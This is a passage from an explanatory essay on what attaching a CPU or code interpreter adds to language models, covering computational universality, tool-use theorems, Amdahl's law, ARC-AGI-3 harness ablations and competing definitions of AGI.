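Finally, building a specialist takes time and money. If a rota program costs $12 in computing to write and test and saves 50 cents a month, it takes two years to pay for itself. A tool can still be worth building for a single use if the model would otherwise fail, as with a long maze or a 20-digit multiplication, but the cost can be high. Fable 5's run through the 25 public games in PRO-LONG, with up to 2,000 actions per game, cost about $1,500. Some tasks also can't wait. If a nurse calls in sick an hour before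 a night shift, the ward needs a replacement before an agent could finish training a model to predict who will agree to cover the shift.

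## What an attached CPU makes possible, and what it cannot help with

Under realistic limits on time and memory, attaching a CPU adds a great deal to a language model. If both were unlimited it would add little, because a language model with enough memory can already run any program. A CPU can't help with calculations that are too long for any processor, and much of the work in an ordinary job isn't calculation.

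### A small controller with unlimited memory

Computer scientists call a machine with a fixed number of internal states a finite automaton. It can add two numbers of any length if it receives their digits in pairs, starting from the right, because it only has to remember the carry. But it can't multiply numbers of every length, because each digit of one number has to be combined with each digit of the other, and long enough numbers have more digits than the machine can remember.

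A Turing machine overcomes this with an unlimited tape, divided into cells that each hold one symbol. A controller with a fixed number of states reads one cell at a time. Depending on the symbol and its own state, it writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. A universal Turing machine can imitate another Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine.

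The controller can be tiny. One universal machine, called U₁₅,₂, has 15 states and two symbols, so a table with 30 entries describes everything it does. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then enters state B if it read a 0 or stays in state A if it read a 1.

Nobody can build an unlimited tape, so a laptop is strictly speaking a finite automaton too. But 16 gigabytes of memory hold about 128 billion bits, which gives the laptop 2 to the power of 128 billion possible states, enough to treat its memory as unlimited for most purposes.

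### A language model as the controller

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a finished language model as the controller. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and he left its weights unchanged. On its own, such a model is a finite automaton if its input has a maximum length and its choice of words involves no randomness. Schuurmans connected it to a memory with labelled entries. One entry held the next prompt, another held the current position on the tape, and numbered entries held the cells of the tape. The system then repeated a cycle:

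1. Software fetched the stored prompt and inserted the symbol from the current cell.
2. The model answered with a short text that gave the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
3. Software recognised these instructions and updated the memory.

The cycle stopped when the next prompt was the word "halt". In this design, the language model acts as the CPU and the attached component only stores information, which reverses their usual roles.

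To prove that the system imitates U₁₅,₂, Schuurmans first showed that the memory matches the machine's tape after every cycle as long as the model answers each prompt correctly. There are only 29 different prompts, since one of the 15 states does the same thing for both symbols. He then ran all 29, and the model answered each correctly. He also limited the surrounding software to operations a finite automaton could perform, such as finding a pattern or adding 1. Otherwise the software might have been universal by itself, which would have made the result trivial.

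Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, objected that this software still did part of the computing. In their version, the model's own text is the memory. The model reads a few symbols at the front of the text and adds its output to the end, and the reading position moves forward one symbol, so the text works like a queue. They built a universal machine of this kind with 2,027 rules, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly with a single fixed prompt. A language model can therefore be universal without a separate module if its text can grow without limit and the software feeds the text back in this unusual way.

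These results require very little of the model. A table with 30 entries could replace Flan-U-PaLM in the first system and the system would still be universal, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Universality therefore can't be what makes a system general in the ordinary sense.

The results also concern only what a system could eventually compute, however long it took. Schuurmans's first system calls the language model at every step. If each call took one second, a billion steps would take about 32 years, while a CPU can carry out a billion instructions in about a second. The actual gap in speed would be even larger, because U₁₅,₂ needs many steps to simulate one instruction of an ordinary computer.

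Reliability was another difficulty. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle, and some other language models failed at the task. He couldn't get reliable answers to prompts with an "if–then–else" condition, so he used plain "if–then" conditions instead. He could guarantee a long run without errors only because he had checked every prompt the model would receive, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new request, such as a town asking for a bridge budget.

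Most importantly, someone still has to give the CPU the right program. Attaching a CPU also doesn't help with problems that no program can solve. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

### Solutions too long to write out

A CPU matters more when the model's output length is limited. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves two theorems that compare a text-only model with the same model connected to a code interpreter.

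Their first theorem states that for some problems, the system with the tool has at least some probability ε of producing a particular correct solution, while the text-only model's probability is below ε. The proof uses an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m binary digits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Only the system with the tool can query the box, so the text-only model has to guess the string, which multiplies its chance of success by 2⁻ᵐ. If the system with the tool succeeds half the time and the string has 20 digits, the text-only model succeeds about once in two million attempts.

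The black box makes the proof easy, but it is artificial, because the text-only model has no way to work out the string. Real programs have steps that a model could write out if it had enough room.

The second theorem deals with that case. Suppose the model has a budget of B tokens for the prompt, its own output and everything that passes between it and the tool. A method is feasible if the model has some chance of writing out a solution by that method within the budget. Lin and Xu prove that for any budget, once a problem is large enough, the model with the tool has all the feasible methods of the text-only model and at least one more.

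The first half of the proof holds because the system can use any text-only method by never calling the tool. The second half follows from the example of a method that checks every whole number from 1 to N. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, however large N is, but a written solution needs at least one token for each number. If N is 10 million and the budget is 16,384 tokens, the limit in Lin and Xu's experiments, the written version is at least 600 times too long.

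This argument leaves out the CPU's running time, and it holds only if the model has some chance of writing the right program and the problem has a short description. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, which they say takes only a few tokens to solve in Python. But the equations have a million coefficients, which count towards the budget if they pass through the model, so the example works only if the numbers are already in a file that the program can read.

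The theorem also compares methods, not answers. A text-only model can't add up the numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one, but it can get the same total by multiplying 10,000,000 by 10,000,001 and halving the result. When such a shortcut exists, the theorem doesn't show that the text-only model will fail.

To test their theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They then counted how many problems it solved at least once in up to 256 attempts. With the interpreter, it did better than the text-only model on all three tests, however many attempts the models had. On 512 very hard competition problems, it solved 15.4% that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 1.8% that the text-only model solved. In theory the system loses nothing by having the tool, because it can always ignore it, but a trained model may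 use it when it shouldn't.

Lin and Xu label the text-only model in this comparison simply "Qwen3 8B", so it may not have had the same extra training. That could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because earlier studies found that text-only models trained with reinforcement learning tend to fall behind the original model when both get many attempts.

The interpreter helped most on problems that a standard algorithm could solve, but it still added about nine percentage points on the most abstract problems. Some of the model's solutions suggest why. In one, it turned a geometry problem into an equation and wrote a program to test every pair of whole numbers that might satisfy it. In another, it guessed a constant from a simple case and tested the guess numerically before looking for a proof.

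Calling the interpreter more often didn't help further. When Lin and Xu changed the training to reward early use of code, the model averaged 3.3 rounds of code per problem on the AIME 2025 competition, up from 1.3, but its accuracy didn't measurably change.

### The argument between Hassabis and LeCun

A public argument in December 2025 also centred on the difference between what a system could compute eventually and what it can compute with limited resources. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun said of human beings on a podcast, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He argued, for example, that people play chess badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

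Hassabis replied on X that a general system is one whose design could in theory learn "anything computable", given enough time, memory and data. He called the human brain and today's AI foundation models approximate Turing machines. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

LeCun gave a fuller answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote that proposes replacing the term AGI. He and his co-authors doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but consider the question irrelevant. They argue that with finite memory, time and attention, "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems", and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

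Simple counting supports the claim about the tiny sliver. Suppose a rule takes the answers to n yes–no questions and gives a yes or a no. There are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, and a rule can give yes or no for each, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible rules. For ten questions, that number has 309 digits. For 100 questions, writing down a typical rule would take about 10³⁰ binary digits, more than all the world's computers can store. Nearly all of these rules are random tables that nobody would want to use, so a system could fail at almost all possible problems and still be good at almost all the problems people care about.

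Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation methods in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that beats blind search on some problems must do worse than blind search on others.

A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a program is told whether each of two lamps is on and has to predict whether a third is on. The three lamps have eight possible patterns. For each input, one pattern has the third lamp on and another has it off, so any prediction rule is right in exactly four of the eight patterns. A rule can be right more than half the time only if some patterns are more common than others. If all three lamps share a switch, for example, a rule that copies the second lamp is always right.

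The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, as Hassabis accepts, but a method can still do well on the problems people actually face, because those are far from a random sample of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, but learning to read, for example, helps with both law and cooking.

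A CPU has little bearing on Hassabis's claim. Schuurmans's results show that a language model with unlimited time and memory could already carry out any computation. Hassabis was also talking about learning, which is harder than running a program that someone else supplies. Even a very short program of 100 bits is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so a learner that tried strings at random would almost never find the program it needed. A CPU can test candidate programs quickly, but it doesn't supply the data to test them on or a good way to choose which to try first.

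The CPU is more relevant to LeCun's claim, because it provides the speed and memory that he said people lack in chess. A mediocre player using a chess engine on a laptop will beat the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. The chess example is therefore a poor argument against the generality of a system with a CPU attached, although it may be a good argument against the generality of the core model. LeCun's broader point still applies to the combined system, because its time and memory are also finite.

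### A search that no processor can finish

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text or file into a string of 256 binary digits. A CPU can do this for a short text in about a millionth of a second, so hashing is an ideal task to offload. Other problems are easy to state and check, but too large for any processor to solve.

To go backwards, from the 256 digits to an input that produces them, nobody knows a method much better than trying one input after another. Each try has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success, so the search takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A machine that made a billion billion tries a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years, and one a million times faster would still need about 4 × 10⁴⁵. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A large quantum computer could in theory reduce the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many. Nobody has proved that there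 is no shortcut, but if someone found one, the improvement would come from the method rather than the processor.

The search becomes easy if the system has some information about the input. If the input is a password of eight lowercase letters, there are only about 209 billion possibilities, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in three and a half minutes. A core model that infers from the context that the input must be such a password therefore helps more than any faster processor could.

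### How much faster the whole job becomes

Even when a CPU makes a calculation almost instant, the rest of the job takes as long as before. Let f be the share of the original time that goes on work the system can offload, and suppose the module does that work s times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a system needs ten hours to plan a town's bridge repairs and spends six of them on calculation, so f is 0.6. If a CPU does the calculation ten times faster, those six hours shrink to 36 minutes. The whole job then takes 4.6 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the calculation took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the job could never be more than 2.5 times faster.

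| Share of the work offloaded | Module 10 times faster | Module 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

Once the module is fast, offloading more of the work usually helps more than making the module faster. In the table, offloading 90% of the work to a module that is only ten times faster gives a larger overall speedup than offloading 60% to one that is 1,000 times faster.

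The formula leaves out the time needed to prepare the problem for the module and read back the result. If this adds an hour to the bridge plan, the remaining work takes five hours and the upper limit falls from 2.5 to 2. Preparing a small calculation can take longer than doing it.

Amdahl's law limits how much sooner a system can finish the same job, but a CPU can also make a larger job practical. With a CPU, the system could compare 10,000 repair schedules instead of the three it might have worked out by hand. It would still need at least four hours, but the plan could be much better. Lin and Xu's model similarly used programs to explore ideas that would have taken too long to test in writing.

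### The work that stays with the core model

The remaining four hours of the bridge plan go to choosing what to aim for, setting up the problem and judging the result. This work is hard to offload to the CPU because nobody can write exact instructions for it. Hardware doesn't make the work impossible for a machine, since the core model also runs on processors.

The council has to choose a goal, such as the cheapest repairs over 30 years or the fewest days on which a bridge is closed. A solver can find the best plan for either goal and calculate that the plan with fewer closures costs, say, $2 million more, but this doesn't settle whether the town should pay. The council could give the solver a rule, such as a price for each day of closure, but someone would still have to choose the price.

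Formulation takes up more of the time when the request is vague. If the council asks for the bridges to be "safe", the system has to decide which loads, floods and inspection intervals to include before the solver can start. Even a fully specified problem needs some formulation. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models on 329 combinatorial problems, both without tools and with Python. To use Python well, the models had to turn constraints written in ordinary language into a program that could search for an answer. Scores rose with Python from 66.9% to 80.9% for GPT-5.5, from 51.7% to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 18.5% to 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning.

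Even GPT-5.5 failed on 19.1% of the problems when it could use Python. Some of these failures may have come from the limit on rounds of tool use, because cutting that limit from eight to four lowered scores by as much as 37 percentage points. The test therefore doesn't isolate mistakes in formulating the problems.

An AGI can easily offload judging a result to a CPU when there is a clear test. To check whether a proposed input produces a given hash, the CPU only has to compute the hash once. Suppose the council also wants a letter telling a village that its only bridge will close for six months. The CPU can check the dates and count the words, but it has no exact test for whether the letter is tactful.

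The system could ask a second language model to score the letter, but that model's judgement would be uncertain too. The council could also set a rule that a program can check, such as requiring the letter to include an apology and the replacement bus times. But a letter could meet both conditions and still offend most of the village.

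## How tests tell a model's ability from that of its tools

If one AI system plans the bridge repairs better than another, it may have a better core model, a better solver or a fuller record of earlier work. An ordinary test can't show which, because it counts how many tasks the whole system gets right, and so measures the model, its memory, its tools and its instructions together.

Researchers isolate a component's contribution with an ablation, in which they remove that component and repeat the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that everything else has to stay the same, including the model, the instructions, the tasks and the token budget. If a researcher takes away the calculator and also allows fewer tokens, either change could explain a lower score.

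### What a drop in score shows

*Harness^2* (2026) reports a typical ablation. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 72.4 on programming, web and office tasks in a basic harness, and 80.8 in an improved one. Removing the improved harness's skills, which are saved instructions for particular kinds of work, lowered the average by 5.3 points to 75.5. Removing its changes to the prompts lowered the average by 1.5 points to 79.3.

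If a test removes one tool at a time and credits each with the resulting drop in score, the credits don't have to add up to the whole gain from the tools. Suppose a model can multiply with either a calculator or a code interpreter, but fails with neither. Removing just one changes nothing, so each gets no credit. Now suppose the model has a long file of records and a program that searches it, each useless without the other. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so the credits add up to twice the gain.

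*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found signs that memory overlaps with tools and skills on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra used their memory 17% and 24% less, respectively, once they could write tools and skills as well as notes. Removing memory from the larger harness might therefore reduce their performance only slightly, even if memory would help a great deal on its own.

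How much a tool adds also depends on the model using it. *Gamma* (2026) tested a harness that checks what agents report during object-handling tasks that rely on memory. The harness added 25.1 points with a model of 0.8 billion weights and 14.8 with one of 9 billion, probably because the smaller model made more mistakes for it to catch.

A small test may not show whether a harness helps. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran the model GPT-OSS-20B on fewer than 90 tasks, four times each, with and without a harness that held no learned content. The score was 5.2 points higher with the harness, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 11.6.

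### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is useful for studying these problems because the same models have played it in very different harnesses. ARC Prize introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, a player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or selects a cell on the board. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

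ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 private games for a competition. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game, without instructions, and earned about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they finished.

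A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. On the public games, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People who gave up don't count, so it describes a typical successful player. If the system completes the level in a actions, it scores

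(h / a)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as people therefore keeps only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. In its official tests, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human count, when the level would be worth at most 4%.

Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is

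(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ≈ 54%.

Moves in the game count as actions, but reasoning and tool calls don't, so a system with a code interpreter could try thousands of routes in its own simulator and then play the best one. A high score therefore shows that the system needed little experience of the game, though it may have done a lot of computing between moves.

### Why ARC Prize kept harnesses out

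ARC Prize at first gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. It argued that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games, and that a future AGI shouldn't need help designed for a particular task.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an extreme example of such help, a "Human Intelligence Harness" that ARC Prize built to contain as much human know-how as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games. OpenClaw, a general harness that ARC Prize adapted and supplied with memory and code execution, scored 5.2%. These entries don't isolate the effect of the know-how, but they show that memory and code execution don't guarantee a good score.

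ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python to search its record of play. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without it.

ARC Prize concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. Its example shows only that success doesn't always carry over. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders had seen, and the harness added 97 points on one and nothing on the other, which is also among the hardest games for people. An average over both games would hide this difference.

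Even a test that provides no tools may not isolate the core model. ARC Prize tests commercial models through their makers' servers, and it acknowledges that a model could be using tools there without ARC Prize knowing. Its testing policy is now to leave code execution and web search off by default and to declare any exception.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's official test, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the harness.

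Sol writes private reasoning before it acts. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 boards of 4,096 cells each, so in long games Sol also lost its early observations.

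OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning, and it used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI argues that the generic harness understated Sol's ability because its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products give them that access. The human testers had a similar advantage, since people normally remember why they made their last move.

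This is good evidence that the harness held Sol back, even though OpenAI was testing its own model. Sol may have seen the public games in training, but that would have helped it in both harnesses. But OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so the result doesn't show which setting mattered more.

### Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize answered that the two kinds of harness measure different things. Its Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, compares models under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Its Provider Adapter harness tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

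The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
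| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Neither harness gave Astra a calculator or a code interpreter. The adapter supplies memory, so the gains come from letting the model build on its earlier thinking. They are not evidence of what a CPU would add.

Astra unexpectedly did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which it can carry forward. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in the adapter column may be due to chance.

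These results also show that no single number describes the harness's contribution, because it depends on the reasoning effort. Going from no reasoning effort in the Standard harness to maximum effort in the adapter adds 63.4 points. Changing the harness first adds 61.5 points, and then raising the effort adds 1.9. Raising the effort first adds 27.5 points, and then changing the harness adds 35.9.

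One way to divide the credit is to average each factor's gain over the two orders in which the harness and effort can be added. This average, called the Shapley value, is 48.7 points for the harness and 14.7 for effort. An ordinary ablation, which starts from the best combination and removes one factor at a time, would credit the harness with 35.9 points and effort with 1.9, leaving 25.6 points unassigned. Much of this overlap arises because the adapter score is already 96.7% without reasoning effort, which leaves almost no room for effort to improve it.

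Comparisons between models are misleading if the harness changes too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The technology news site TNW first repeated this comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the new model accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap, and the other 37.2 came with the change of harness.

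The comparison with people also depends on the harness. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The human testers could use their own memories, so giving Astra a memory makes the conditions more alike, although its memory may be far more exact than theirs. The conditions are less alike in PRO-LONG, where Astra could write its own tools but the human testers had no code interpreter.

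Action efficiency also leaves out the money spent. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before the bonus.

### Scores with and without tools

The simplest way to find out what tools add is to test the same model on the same tasks with and without them. Companies often publish only one of these scores. OpenAI's page lists a score of 57.2% for Astra with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but no score without tools. For ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on a computer screen, it lists only the score without tools, 92.7%.

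On the same page, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Its lead over Astra could come from the core model, better search tools or better decisions about when to search. Comparing the two models' scores without tools would show whether the lead remains.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) reports accuracy with and without tools, and the tools didn't always help. It tested versions of the models Qwen and Kimi on science questions and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, using two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. Removing the tools lowered accuracy in three of four cases in ZeroClaw but raised it in three of four in OpenCode.

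Kimi attempted each of the 30 AIME problems four times in OpenCode. It got 104 of the 120 attempts right with tools and 116 without. Without tools, it solved 29 problems every time and never solved the last one, but with tools it solved every problem at least once. The tools made it less reliable overall but may have let it solve one more problem. The researchers removed the tools' descriptions along with the tools, so the shorter instructions may have caused part of the improvement without tools.

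Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a much larger claim for tools. Strands, which makes software for building agents, gave Claude Opus 5 file search, a command line and Python. The model wrote 734 scripts and completed every level of 25 games. Strands compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's earlier score of 30.16% and credits the difference to its harness.

The two scores come from different games. One covers 25 games, which matches the size of the public set, while ARC Prize measured the other, 30.16%, on the semi-private set. ARC Prize called the public games easier in its original paper but harder in its later testing policy. Strands calls its harness minimal and general, but the harness's code uses tools from PRO-LONG, which was developed for these games.

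Its result is therefore a reason to run Opus 5 on the same 25 games without the tools. The PRO-LONG experiments of Fox and colleagues are better evidence of what code adds, because they kept the model and games the same. Adding Python raised GPT-5.5's score by about 11 points.

### Three diagnostic comparisons

Suppose the hospital's rota system scores 90% with its constraint solver, and the managers want to know what would happen if the software or the work changed. Three comparisons that combine the methods above would help. They are a proposal, not an established test, and the example scores are made up.

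The managers could start by removing the solver and giving the system the same rotas. If the score falls from 90% to 20%, the core model depends on the solver for most of this task. That wouldn't show that the model is bad at everything else, since most managers would also struggle to plan a month for 40 nurses by hand. If the score falls only to 88%, the solver adds little on these rotas, though it might still matter on larger ones.

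For this comparison to be fair, the model needs enough tokens to work out the rota in writing, and its instructions should state that the solver is gone. If they don't, the model might waste its attempts calling a missing tool, as Llama 3.1 8B often did in an earlier experiment. The model's training can also distort the result. Feng and colleagues' model came to write code in nearly every answer, so it had little practice working without the interpreter. OpenAI objected to the generic harness for a similar reason. Letting the model practise without the tool before the test would reduce this problem, but it would also change the model.

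Engineers could also give the solver a new input language, invented after the model's training, and supply the model with a ten-page manual. The solver would be as powerful as before, so a lower score than with the familiar language would suggest that the model had learned to use one product rather than how to use a solver from instructions.

Let N be the score without a solver, F the score with the familiar one and U the score with the unfamiliar one. The share of the solver's benefit that the model keeps is

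(U − N) / (F − N).

If the scores are 20%, 90% and 76%, the model keeps 80% of the benefit. The ratio means little when F is close to N, because the solver then provides hardly any benefit to keep.

The manual itself could lower the score by filling the model's input with text. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tested agents whose set of tools kept growing. When researchers added formal descriptions of the tools to one method's stored experience, its score fell from 36.9% to 30.3%. To check for this, the engineers could add ten pages of irrelevant text to the test with the familiar solver. They should also repeat the test later without the manual. Reading the manual doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will have to learn the tool again unless the harness saves the manual or some notes.

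The last comparison uses a task for which no module exists. ARC-AGI-3 nearly meets this condition, because nobody has written a solver for a game that nobody outside the test has seen. Running the task with and without a code interpreter shows whether the core model can learn the game and plan its moves itself, or has to write a tool to do so. A system that does well only with the interpreter needs a CPU, but it doesn't need someone else to supply the method. Whether that is enough for generality depends on the definition of AGI.

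A task may not stay new for long. ARC Prize believes that recent models were trained on puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks, perhaps many of them. While solving one of the benchmark puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours, in which green is 3 and magenta is 6, although its instructions didn't mention the benchmark or the code. A model trained on similar puzzles may already have learned a method that it was supposed to discover during the test. Testers therefore need new tasks each time that differ in kind from the published examples.

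The tasks should also include work that a program can't score. ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite win, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the open-endedness of the real world. Writing the letter about the closed bridge would be a useful addition. Villagers could rate several letters without knowing whether a person or a system wrote each one, and the testers would need enough villagers to average out differences in taste.

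## Whether a system with attached modules counts as general

Definitions of AGI measure different things, so attaching a CPU can make a model more general under one definition but not under another. In the example model, the CPU fixes only one weakness, long multiplication, which makes it easy to see what counts towards generality under each definition.

### Judging a system by what it does

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a game or a job. Their measure for an agent π is

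Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

The agent includes everything between the observations and the actions, so the CPU is part of it. Attaching one raises the example model's score if the model uses it well, because some environments reward correct multiplication. A fixed multiplier raises the score only slightly, but a CPU that the model can program helps in many more environments. However, the measure has no threshold above which an agent is general, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment.

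Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible because no agent with finite resources could do well in every environment a program can produce. This is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of AI research, but a measure can still rank agents that all fall far short of the maximum.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, also judge a system by its capabilities and not by the processes behind them. They grade performance and generality separately. A "Competent AGI", for example, performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. Their chart places calculator software at level 0, as a narrow tool that isn't AI.

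By this standard, the combined system gets full credit for the task the CPU performs, but one extra task hardly affects its grade. A code interpreter matters more because it helps with many tasks, from statistics to scheduling. The grade also depends on whether the people in the comparison can use tools. Morris and colleagues leave this open but suggest that it should depend on how people normally do the task. Accountants use calculators, so in accounting the CPU only brings the model up to their level.

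OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't exclude tools, and few paid jobs require long multiplication by hand, so an attached CPU counts towards generality to the extent that it helps the system do paid work. But a system is hardly autonomous if engineers have to attach a new module for each new kind of work. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a standard because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

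### Judging a system by what it can learn

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system scores higher if it needs less prior knowledge and practice, and if the new tasks differ more from those it has already met. A fixed multiplication module does not raise the score, because it is built-in knowledge.

Adding a programmable CPU to a model could produce a more intelligent system by Chollet's measure. Suppose the model has to work out a ward's unwritten rules from rotas that the manager has approved. On its own it needs 300 rotas, but with the CPU it can test thousands of possible rules against each rota and needs only 30. As long as its makers didn't supply the rules, the combined system is more intelligent by this measure because it acquires the skill with a tenth of the experience.

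Yudkowsky also describes general intelligence as the ability that lets people learn a huge variety of domains for which they have no instincts. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. An AGI could likewise learn domains that nobody had prepared it for. It could perform worse than a human and still be general.

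A fixed multiplier resembles the bee's instinct. It doesn't make the example model more general in Yudkowsky's sense, and the model could be general without it. The example doesn't show whether the model is general in this sense, because the model's training covered law, cooking and physics. Someone would have to test it in a domain its training didn't cover.

### Metaculus's rule about a single system

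The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a single unified system has to pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It should be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or describe what is on the screen while it plays. The requirement for a unified system is meant to exclude separate programs joined together just for these tests.

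The example model seems unified enough, since it decides when to multiply and can explain why it needed the product. But a good explanation is now weak evidence of unity, because engineers could connect a language model to four separate programs and have it describe results it did nothing to produce. A better check would be a task that needs two of the abilities at once, such as a mathematics problem about a pattern the system had discovered in the game.

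### A battery of human abilities

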